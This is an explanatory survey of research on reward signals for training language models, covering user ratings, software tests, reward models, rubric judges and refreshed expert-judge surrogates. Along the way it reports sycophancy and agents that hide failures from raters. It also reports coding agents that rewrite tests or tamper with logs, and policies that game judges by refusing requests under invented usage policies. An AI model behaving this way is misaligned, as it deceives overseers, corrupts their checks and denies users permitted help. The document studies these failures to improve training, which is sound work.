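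No user had rated the replies that the model wrote during training, so the new signal was presumably a prediction of users' ratings. But prediction errors can't be the whole explanation, because actual users seemed to like the update too. OpenAI had run an A/B test before the release, giving different versions to randomly chosen users and comparing their reactions. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy that might have supported them. It went with the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision.

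*Who's in Charge?* (2026) found a similar pattern in user feedback on Anthropic's Claude. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that could distort their beliefs, values or actions. When the distortion seemed to have happened, approval was still above average if the user had come to believe something false, but well below average if the user's values or actions had been affected. One explanation is that people can regret an action but can't object to a false belief while they still hold it. The ratings came only from users who chose to give them, so they may not represent everyone.

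### Errors that every rater shares

The users who thought they had a ticket judged only what they could see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes how feedback goes wrong in such cases. In one example, an AI agent installs software and can hide error messages from a rater who reads only the log.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the installation works half the time. A success is worth 6, a reported failure −5, a hidden failure −8, and not trying 0. If the log has no record of the installation, the rater thinks the agent is equally likely to have hidden a failure or never tried, and so scores the log at −4, the average of −8 and 0.

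| Policy | Average score from rater | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Install and report any failure | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Install and hide any failure | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Don't install | −4.0 | 0 |

Training on this rater's scores teaches the agent to hide failures, even though the rater is careful and suspects concealment half the time. Reporting a failure would score higher than hiding it only if that suspicion rose above 62.5%. Averaging the scores of a thousand raters with the same log and the same suspicion wouldn't help, because they would all give silence a −4. Averaging helped with Goldberg's psychologists because their errors were random.

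Lang and colleagues prove a general result for cases where what happened fully determines what the rater sees. A policy that is best by the raters' scores but not truly best must do at least one of two things, compared with a truly best policy that the scores would not select. It may make raters overestimate it more, for example by hiding errors, which the paper calls deceptive inflation. Or it may sacrifice real value so that raters underestimate it less, which the paper calls overjustification. A student does this by spending a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

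### Correcting for what raters believe

If developers knew what a rater believed, they could interpret the score differently. In the installation example, they would know that −4 is the average of the values of a hidden failure and of not trying. But a hidden failure could be worth −8 and not trying 0, or the reverse, which would make hidden failures harmless. The developers would need further feedback, such as a score for a case where the rater knows that the agent didn't try. If that score is 0, a hidden failure must be worth −8.

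Lang and colleagues tried this kind of correction in four small simulations where standard training chose the wrong policy. The corrected method chose the best policy in three, but they attribute one of those successes to luck because the feedback still fitted more than one set of values. They also prove that if the feedback fits only one set of values, small mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small mistakes in the result.

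Nobody can list a rater's beliefs about everything an agent might have done, so Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest modeling only the features that matter to the rater. In one of their examples, an evaluator misses a security flaw in some code. Suppose the evaluator scores working code 10, or −20 if they notice a flaw in it. A noticed flaw then lowers the score by 30 points. If developers know that the evaluator overlooked a flaw in another program and scored that program 10, they can correct its score to −20. If the evaluator never notices a flaw in any program, the feedback contains no information about how bad flaws are, and a reward that favors flaws would fit it just as well.

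This is only theory so far. Developers would have to find out what evaluators noticed, and Lang and Forré's proposal to estimate this from a large AI model's internal features is untested.

It may be easier to change what raters believe. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes a choice between a short road along a cliff and a longer, safer one. A rater who assumes that the trained car will drive perfectly may prefer the short road, and the car may then learn to take it and fall off. In a study with human participants, changing people's beliefs about an agent's abilities changed their preferences. Telling raters accurately what a system can and can't do might therefore improve their labels with little effort.

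### Rewards from tests and checkers

Software tests can detect errors that people overlook, and their results don't depend on how confident an answer sounds. Developers use them, along with programs that check answers to math problems, in reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. Running a test usually takes far less time than getting a human judgment, though someone has to write the test first.

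Hard problems can still require many samples. If a policy solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 attempts has a 1.6% chance of including a success. If none succeeds, all 16 get the same reward, and a method such as GRPO has no differences to learn from.

A passing test shows only that the program worked on the inputs tried. A program that fails on a random 5% of inputs will pass two random tests 90% of the time and 34 tests 17% of the time. Training makes this worse because it rewards any program whose errors fall outside the tests, including one that only stores the expected answers.

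The choice of tests mattered a great deal in a programming experiment by Wen and colleagues. Their problems had 34 tests on average, but they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest because evaluators in a pilot study had typically written two or three simple tests of their own. This reward correlated with evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as different evaluators' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63), while passing all the tests correlated at only 0.49. The two easiest tests were therefore a good surrogate for hurried evaluators' judgment but a poor one for correctness. In one case, the trained model's program passed 27% of all the tests and the original model's passed 58%, yet the evaluator's own tests found errors only in the original model's program. When the researchers trained on actual correctness instead, correctness improved and wrong outputs misled people far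 less often.

Even a complete set of tests doesn't measure whether the code is secure or easy for other programmers to read, or whether it does what the user wanted in situations the tests don't cover. A program that grades math problems usually checks only the final answer, so a lucky guess gets the same score as a sound derivation.

In their 2026 survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues describe models that guess the correct answer and then present reasoning they didn't use to reach it. They also describe coding agents that rewrite the tests, or interfere with the logs and other channels developers use to observe them. In these cases, improving test coverage won't help unless developers also keep the tests out of the agent's reach. The survey cites evidence that a model trained on harmless-looking shortcuts can go on to deceive its overseers in other tasks.

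Errors in tests are easier to correct than errors in human approval. When developers find a program that passes the tests but doesn't work, they can add a test that it fails and run that test on every later program.

### Waiting for real outcomes

Outcomes can reveal what raters and tests both miss. A traveler who gave a thumbs-up to a booking confirmation will learn at the airport that it was false, but only long after the conversation.

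*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta uses outcomes to improve AI characters that people chat with for entertainment and company. The goal was engagement, meaning how many people used the characters and how much. To measure it, the team gave each new model to a random group of users for seven days. Training runs often involve thousands of updates. If each one needed a week-long test, 10,000 updates would take about 190 years.

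Nie and colleagues say that they could not optimize engagement directly because it isn't differentiable. Policy-gradient methods don't require a differentiable reward, so the delay in measuring engagement is the more serious obstacle. It is also hard to assign credit to individual replies, because whether someone returns next week depends on many replies and on events unrelated to the chatbot.

The team therefore trained mainly on a reward model fitted to paid annotators' comparisons and used engagement to check the results. Of the eight models it released between July 2024 and April 2025, seven increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in how widely people used the characters and 19.4% in how much they used them. The eighth model had passed the same internal evaluations before release, so the live test revealed something the surrogates had missed. But engagement is also only a proxy.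 People may chat longer because they enjoy it or because they find it hard to stop, and the experiment can't distinguish the two.

### Predicting the reaction

Developers can avoid waiting for an outcome by training a model to predict it and using the prediction as the reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this by predicting whether users of Meta's AI assistant would attach a heart symbol to a reply. They chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be active again one to two weeks later.

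Only about one reply in 1,000 gets a heart, so a developer would need about 1.6 million replies from each version of the model to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% increase in that rate at the 95% confidence level. A predictor can score any reply immediately. Han and colleagues trained theirs on a million examples and used it to score ten versions of the assistant that had not been optimized for hearts. Across these versions, the average prediction correlated at 0.95 with the actual rate of hearts.

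They then trained a 70-billion-parameter model on rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts combined. In a live test, users gave 9.7% more hearts when the weight on predicted hearts was 0.1, and 28% more when it was 0.3. The predictor therefore remained useful under optimization, at least for increasing hearts. But helpfulness and safety scores fell in both cases, and helpfulness fell further with the larger weight. The assistant's tone also became more bubbly, and strong optimization produced endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

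Users often give hearts when they say goodbye, which probably explains those endings. They also rarely give hearts to refusals, even when refusing is right, so the predictor penalized appropriate refusals. A correlation of 0.95 across ten ordinary models revealed neither problem, because none of those models had been trained to exploit the predictor.

Nie and colleagues were more cautious with such predictors. They tried to predict several user reactions but found the live data noisy even after extensive filtering. They used only two predictions, whether a user would continue the conversation and whether the user would give a thumbs-up, and only to select examples for the model to imitate. They consider it an open question how to use such signals in reinforcement learning.

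### Judging code without running it

A reward model can also score a program by reading it, which saves the time and equipment needed to run it. But programs are difficult to judge this way, because changing one character can break a program while leaving it looking almost the same. The people in Wen and colleagues' experiment could run tests, and they still misjudged 31% of the original model's programs. They misjudged 46% of the trained model's programs, because the programs had become harder to judge, not because the evaluators had become less skilled. A reward model's accuracy on old programs can therefore overstate its accuracy on the programs that training produces.

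High accuracy may not be enough even without this change. Suppose a policy writes 1,000 programs, of which 50 work and 950 don't, and a predictor correctly classifies 90% of each group. It approves 45 working programs and 95 broken ones, so about two-thirds of the rewards go to programs that fail.

The same predictor is much more useful for deciding which programs to run. Testing only the 140 it approves would find 45 of the 50 working programs with 86% fewer runs. The predictor's errors would mean missing five working programs, but no program that fails the tests would be rewarded, because the reward would depend on the test results.

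## Can richer or refreshed surrogates keep more of the judgment?

Stories and research plans can't be checked with anything like a software test, so developers who train models to write them still need a surrogate. They can train it on an expert's written reasons as well as the scores, and they can collect new judgments as the policy changes. Ye and Benton tried both and measured how much of the benefit of direct expert supervision a cheaper judge could keep.

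### Measuring what a cheaper judge keeps

In one setting, Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, wrote 1,000-word stories on suggested topics. In the other, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 read a proposal for AI alignment research and planned the best first experiment. Claude Opus 4.1 stood in for the human expert on the stories, and Opus 4.5 did so on the plans. Each wrote a detailed critique of every output, then scored it from 0 to 100. The surrogate was a weak judge built from the same model as the policy.

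Training directly on about 100,000 of the expert's scores raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. Further training led to mode collapse, in which a model produces nearly the same output every time. The researchers therefore cut the runs short by hand and treated the score at that point as the maximum. They rated each cheaper method by the performance gap recovered,

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{J_{\text{judge}}-J_{\text{start}}}{J_{\text{expert}}-J_{\text{start}}}$$

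where each $J$ is the expert's average score for a policy: one trained with the cheaper judge, the untrained one, and one trained on the expert's own scores. A judge whose policy gained 19.5 points on stories would recover half the gap.

When the weak judge followed the expert's grading instructions, it recovered 8% of the gap for stories (about 3 points) and 39% for plans (about 7 points). Even these figures are somewhat generous, because the researchers used the expert to pick the checkpoint just before scores started to fall.

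### Optimize, stop, relabel, refit

To improve on this, Ye and Benton worked in a cycle. The expert grades a batch of the policy's outputs, and the developer uses the grades to adapt the weak judge. The policy then trains against the judge until the expert's scores fall or a set number of steps has passed, and the cycle repeats with a new batch. Stopping in time matters because Ye and Benton found over-optimization hard to reverse.

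They adapted the judge in two main ways. In the first, the expert model compared its own gradings of ten outputs with the weak judge's and wrote a rubric, a list of criteria with instructions for scoring them. The researchers generated 10 or 20 rubrics at a time and kept the three whose scores best matched the expert's on other outputs. In the second, they fine-tuned the weak judge to reproduce the expert's critiques and scores. The table shows how much of the gap each method recovered and how many fewer expert gradings it needed than direct training.

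| Judge | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Weak judge, not adapted | 8% | 39% |
| Weak judge with rubrics | Up to 35%, 50 times fewer gradings | About 35%, 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on critiques, small batches | About 80%, up to 20 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on critiques, large batches | 100%, 3 times fewer | 100% |

For the plans, the judge did no better with rubrics than without them. In both settings, new rubrics after the first refresh added little. Fine-tuning worked much better but needed thousands of critiques at the start, because training the story judge on only a few made it agree less with the expert.

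The refreshed judges seem to have learned something that carries over to new policies. The researchers used judges from different rounds of the story experiment to train new policies from scratch. All the judges agreed about equally well with the expert on the untrained policy's stories, but only those from the second and third rounds recovered the full gap. The first-round judge was trained on no stories produced by optimization, so it had less information about the faults that optimization brings out.

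### Why agreement falls during training

The judge's agreement with the expert fell as each policy trained, and fell faster for judges that were easier to exploit. Part of the decline can happen even if neither grader changes. Suppose the expert scores a story on coherence plus originality, while the judge scores it on coherence plus polish, and the three qualities vary independently. If coherence has a variance of 4 and the others have a variance of 1, the two sets of scores correlate at $4/5$, or 0.80. Suppose training then makes nearly every story coherent, and the variance of coherence drops to 0.25. Most of the remaining variation in each grader's scores comes from the quality the other doesn't score, so the correlation falls to $0.25/1.25$, or 0.20.

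Training also produces stories unlike those the judge has seen, and it favors the ones the judge overrates. In the rubric runs, the judge gave later stories nearly full marks, which left few differences to learn from. New rubrics usually failed to restore the original level of agreement.

Agreement is still a useful guide. If a training step of size $\eta$ makes each output more likely in proportion to the judge's advantage $A_{\text{judge}}$, meaning its score minus the average for that prompt, then the expert's average score changes by about

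$$\Delta J_{\text{expert}}\approx\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[R_{\text{expert}}(y)\,A_{\text{judge}}(y)\big]$$

where $R_{\text{expert}}$ is the expert's score. This is positive whenever the two graders' scores for the same prompt are positively correlated. But Ye and Benton found that such estimates were too optimistic and often predicted gains while the expert's scores were falling. They suggest that faults such as incoherence, made-up facts or excessive length can cause a sudden collapse. The formula also treats each output's probability as separate, whereas changing a network's parameters affects many outputs at once.

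### Reasons or scores?

To test whether the written critiques mattered, the researchers trained another story judge on the expert's scores alone, with as much data as in the large-batch runs. Each update restored its agreement with the expert, but every time the policy over-optimized against it within 200 steps. Judges trained on critiques lasted much longer before this happened. Judges also learned just as well from critiques without scores as from critiques with them.

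The scores-only judge also scored immediately, while the others wrote a critique first. Its weakness could therefore come from learning less about the expert's reasons or from not reasoning before scoring.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) helps to separate these explanations. The study used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as the gold-standard judge and fitted smaller judges to its scores on about 164,000 examples. Some of these judges scored immediately and others reasoned first. After fitting, the two kinds differed much less in how well they agreed with the gold judge on existing outputs, but policies trained against the non-reasoning judges soon over-optimized, while those trained against the reasoning judges reached very high gold scores.

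Reasoning at grading time was not enough. The reasoning judges also needed to learn from the gold judge's written reasoning, and rewarding them only for predicting its scores did not work as well. Giving non-reasoning judges rubrics written by the gold judge was not enough either. A judge seems to need both the expert's reasons and the chance to apply them to each case. This takes a lot of compute. Liu and colleagues used as many machines to run the reasoning judge as to train the policy.

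### Copying the expert's blind spots

The policies with the highest gold scores got those scores by refusing the user's request, inventing a usage policy that prohibited it, and adding a note saying that the refusal was appropriate. The gold judge rated these replies highly even though its grading instructions included a rule to discourage replies written to win points. The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative-writing portion of Arena-Hard, a benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares replies, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

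In this experiment the surrogate reproduced the gold judge's judgment well enough to pass on its mistakes. The same could have happened in Ye and Benton's experiments. Recovering 100% of the gap means the policy scored as well with Opus as one trained on Opus's own scores, but it doesn't show that people would admire the stories. The research-plan judge and its expert were also both Claude models, so the judge may have learned the expert's judgment more easily than it would have learned a person's. The researchers tested two tasks and ran each method only once or twice, and runs with identical data sometimes varied considerably.

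Human critiques would also be slow to collect. The smallest fine-tuning run for stories used 3,000 critiques at the start and 1,500 at each refresh. If a critique took half an hour, the initial batch and two refreshes would take an expert 3,000 hours, or about a year and a half of full-time work.

### Rubrics and what they leave out

A rubric makes the surrogate's standards visible, which a reward model's parameters do not. In rubric-based training, a language model decides whether an output meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that it meets:

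$$R=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge marks the output as meeting it and 0 otherwise. Optimization can exploit either the judge's decisions or the choice of criteria.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured both on medical and science questions. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria the judge had newly credited and calculated the share, by weight, that three frontier models unanimously rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% for medicine and from 63% to 75% for science. With the strong judge, it did not rise and stayed between 15% and 28%. Typical mistakes were crediting answers that met only half of a two-part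 criterion or mentioned the right topic without making the required claim.

The strong judge did not solve the second problem. The three frontier models preferred the trained medical model's answers 85.8% of the time with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers 78.4% of the time without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness but 0.85 points lower for accuracy and 2.91 points lower for conciseness.

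A possible reason is that criteria rewarding an answer for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria about correctness or things to avoid carried only 8.6%. It is easier to list what an answer should contain than all the ways it could go wrong. For example, a medical rubric might give 4 points for stating the dose, 3 for listing drug interactions, 2 for telling the patient to ask a pharmacist, and 1 for making no false claims. A long answer that covers everything but includes a dangerous falsehood would score 0.9, while a short, accurate answer that leaves out the interactions would score 0.7.

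Mahmoud and colleagues present this explanation as a correlation. They did not rerun training with different weights, and the judges without a rubric were also language models that could share biases. But their evidence clearly shows that a judge can apply a rubric well and still reward worse answers.

They also found a way to detect one kind of over-optimization without an outside judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in context, then compared the log-probability of those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns the rubric's criteria during training. It tracked the frontier models' rubric scores closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 within each run, and the best checkpoint by this measure was within 100 steps of the best by those scores. This could reduce the need for expert grading. In Ye and Benton's rubric runs, most expert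 gradings went toward checking for over-optimization and choosing between prompts. The measure can't detect what the rubric omits, because it uses the rubric as its standard.

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes rubric exploitation as overfitting to a single estimate of quality. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tries to prevent this by randomly leaving out some criteria at each training step, so that the policy can't tailor its answers to one fixed list. Like KL limits and ensembles, this may make errors harder to exploit, but it adds no information about what people value, so a rubric that omits accuracy will still omit it. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead tries to repair faulty rubrics before training. Developers can also add criteria that penalize faults, but only faults that someone has noticed.

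### Several scores in place of one

A rubric contains many judgments, but adding them into one reward hides how an answer earned it. Developers could keep the scores separate for longer. *Rubric Dropout* mentions a method, GDPO, that normalizes each part of the reward separately within a group of answers, instead of normalizing only the total. The invented example below shows the difference for four answers, each scored for accuracy and style. The last column is the sum of the two scores after each is normalized by subtracting its average across the four answers and dividing by its standard deviation.

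| Answer | Accuracy | Style | Plain sum | Sum after separate normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.42 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.58 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.42 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.73 |

The plain sum gives a stylish but inaccurate answer (answer 4) the same score as accurate but dull ones (answers 1 and 3). Separate normalization ranks answer 4 lower, but only because accuracy varied less than style in this group and so received more weight. If half of the answers had been inaccurate, the two qualities would have counted equally. The trade-off therefore depends on what the policy wrote, not on anyone's view of how much accuracy matters. *Rubric Dropout* describes GDPO as a way to get a finer training signal, not as a defense against reward hacking.

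Separate scores are more useful for monitoring than distributional rewards. In the medical experiment, a developer who tracked accuracy and completeness separately would have seen one fall while the other rose. Distributional rewards give a range for one overall score, so they would not show which quality had changed.

### Expert judgment that current judges don't reproduce

The research-plan experiment assumed that a strong model could stand in for an alignment researcher. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models can predict which AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores.

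In *TASTE*, two researchers comparing the same pair of proposals preferred the same one only 53% of the time before discussion. Afterward, researchers agreed with those outside their discussion 49% of the time, so discussion did not improve agreement overall. Agreement with outsiders rose to 68% only for judgments that researchers made with strong confidence after discussion. Discussion had brought the OpenAI researchers who judged summaries much closer together, but they were agreeing with the people they had just talked to.

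Recordings of the discussions show why people disagreed. In 17% of cases someone had misread the proposal, and in 9% someone did not know of relevant earlier work. More time or information could correct these errors. But 23% of disagreements came from different expectations about things like how well a technique would work, and 21% came from weighing importance, novelty and practicality differently.

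For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a confident researcher's scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that other researchers agree with these labels 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and every other model was within the range expected from guessing. Those models include Opus 4.5, which served as the expert in Ye and Benton's research-plan experiment. The tasks differ, since one concerns whole proposals and the other first experiments, but the result gives strong reason to doubt that a judge that matches Opus 4.5 has captured a researcher's judgment.

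Giving the models examples of researchers' preferences helped some of them but not others. Their explanations suggest that they often used shortcuts, such as checking which techniques a particular researcher liked. They also paid too much attention to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18, which is well below chance and suggests that it was applying a different standard from the researchers' rather than guessing.

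More reasoning raised Fable 5's score from 48% to 60%. Fable 5 was the only model that improved with more reasoning both when comparing two proposals and when scoring them one at a time. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

One LessWrong reader of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time to reach a considered opinion. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. The models wrote little, could not search the web, and had no discussion stage. Human agreement and model accuracy might both rise with more effort, so the 17-point gap may not be permanent.

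Models do much better when they are judged by experimental results. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed a series of experiments for eight fixed research problems, and a separate coding agent ran them. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much compute as the best human expert to reach the same result, though the margin of error is wide. But these problems were chosen in advance, while much of the disagreement in *TASTE* was about which problems were worth working on. The *TASTE* labels also record only which proposals researchers preferred, not which would have produced better research, so a model that disagrees with them isn't necessarily wrong.
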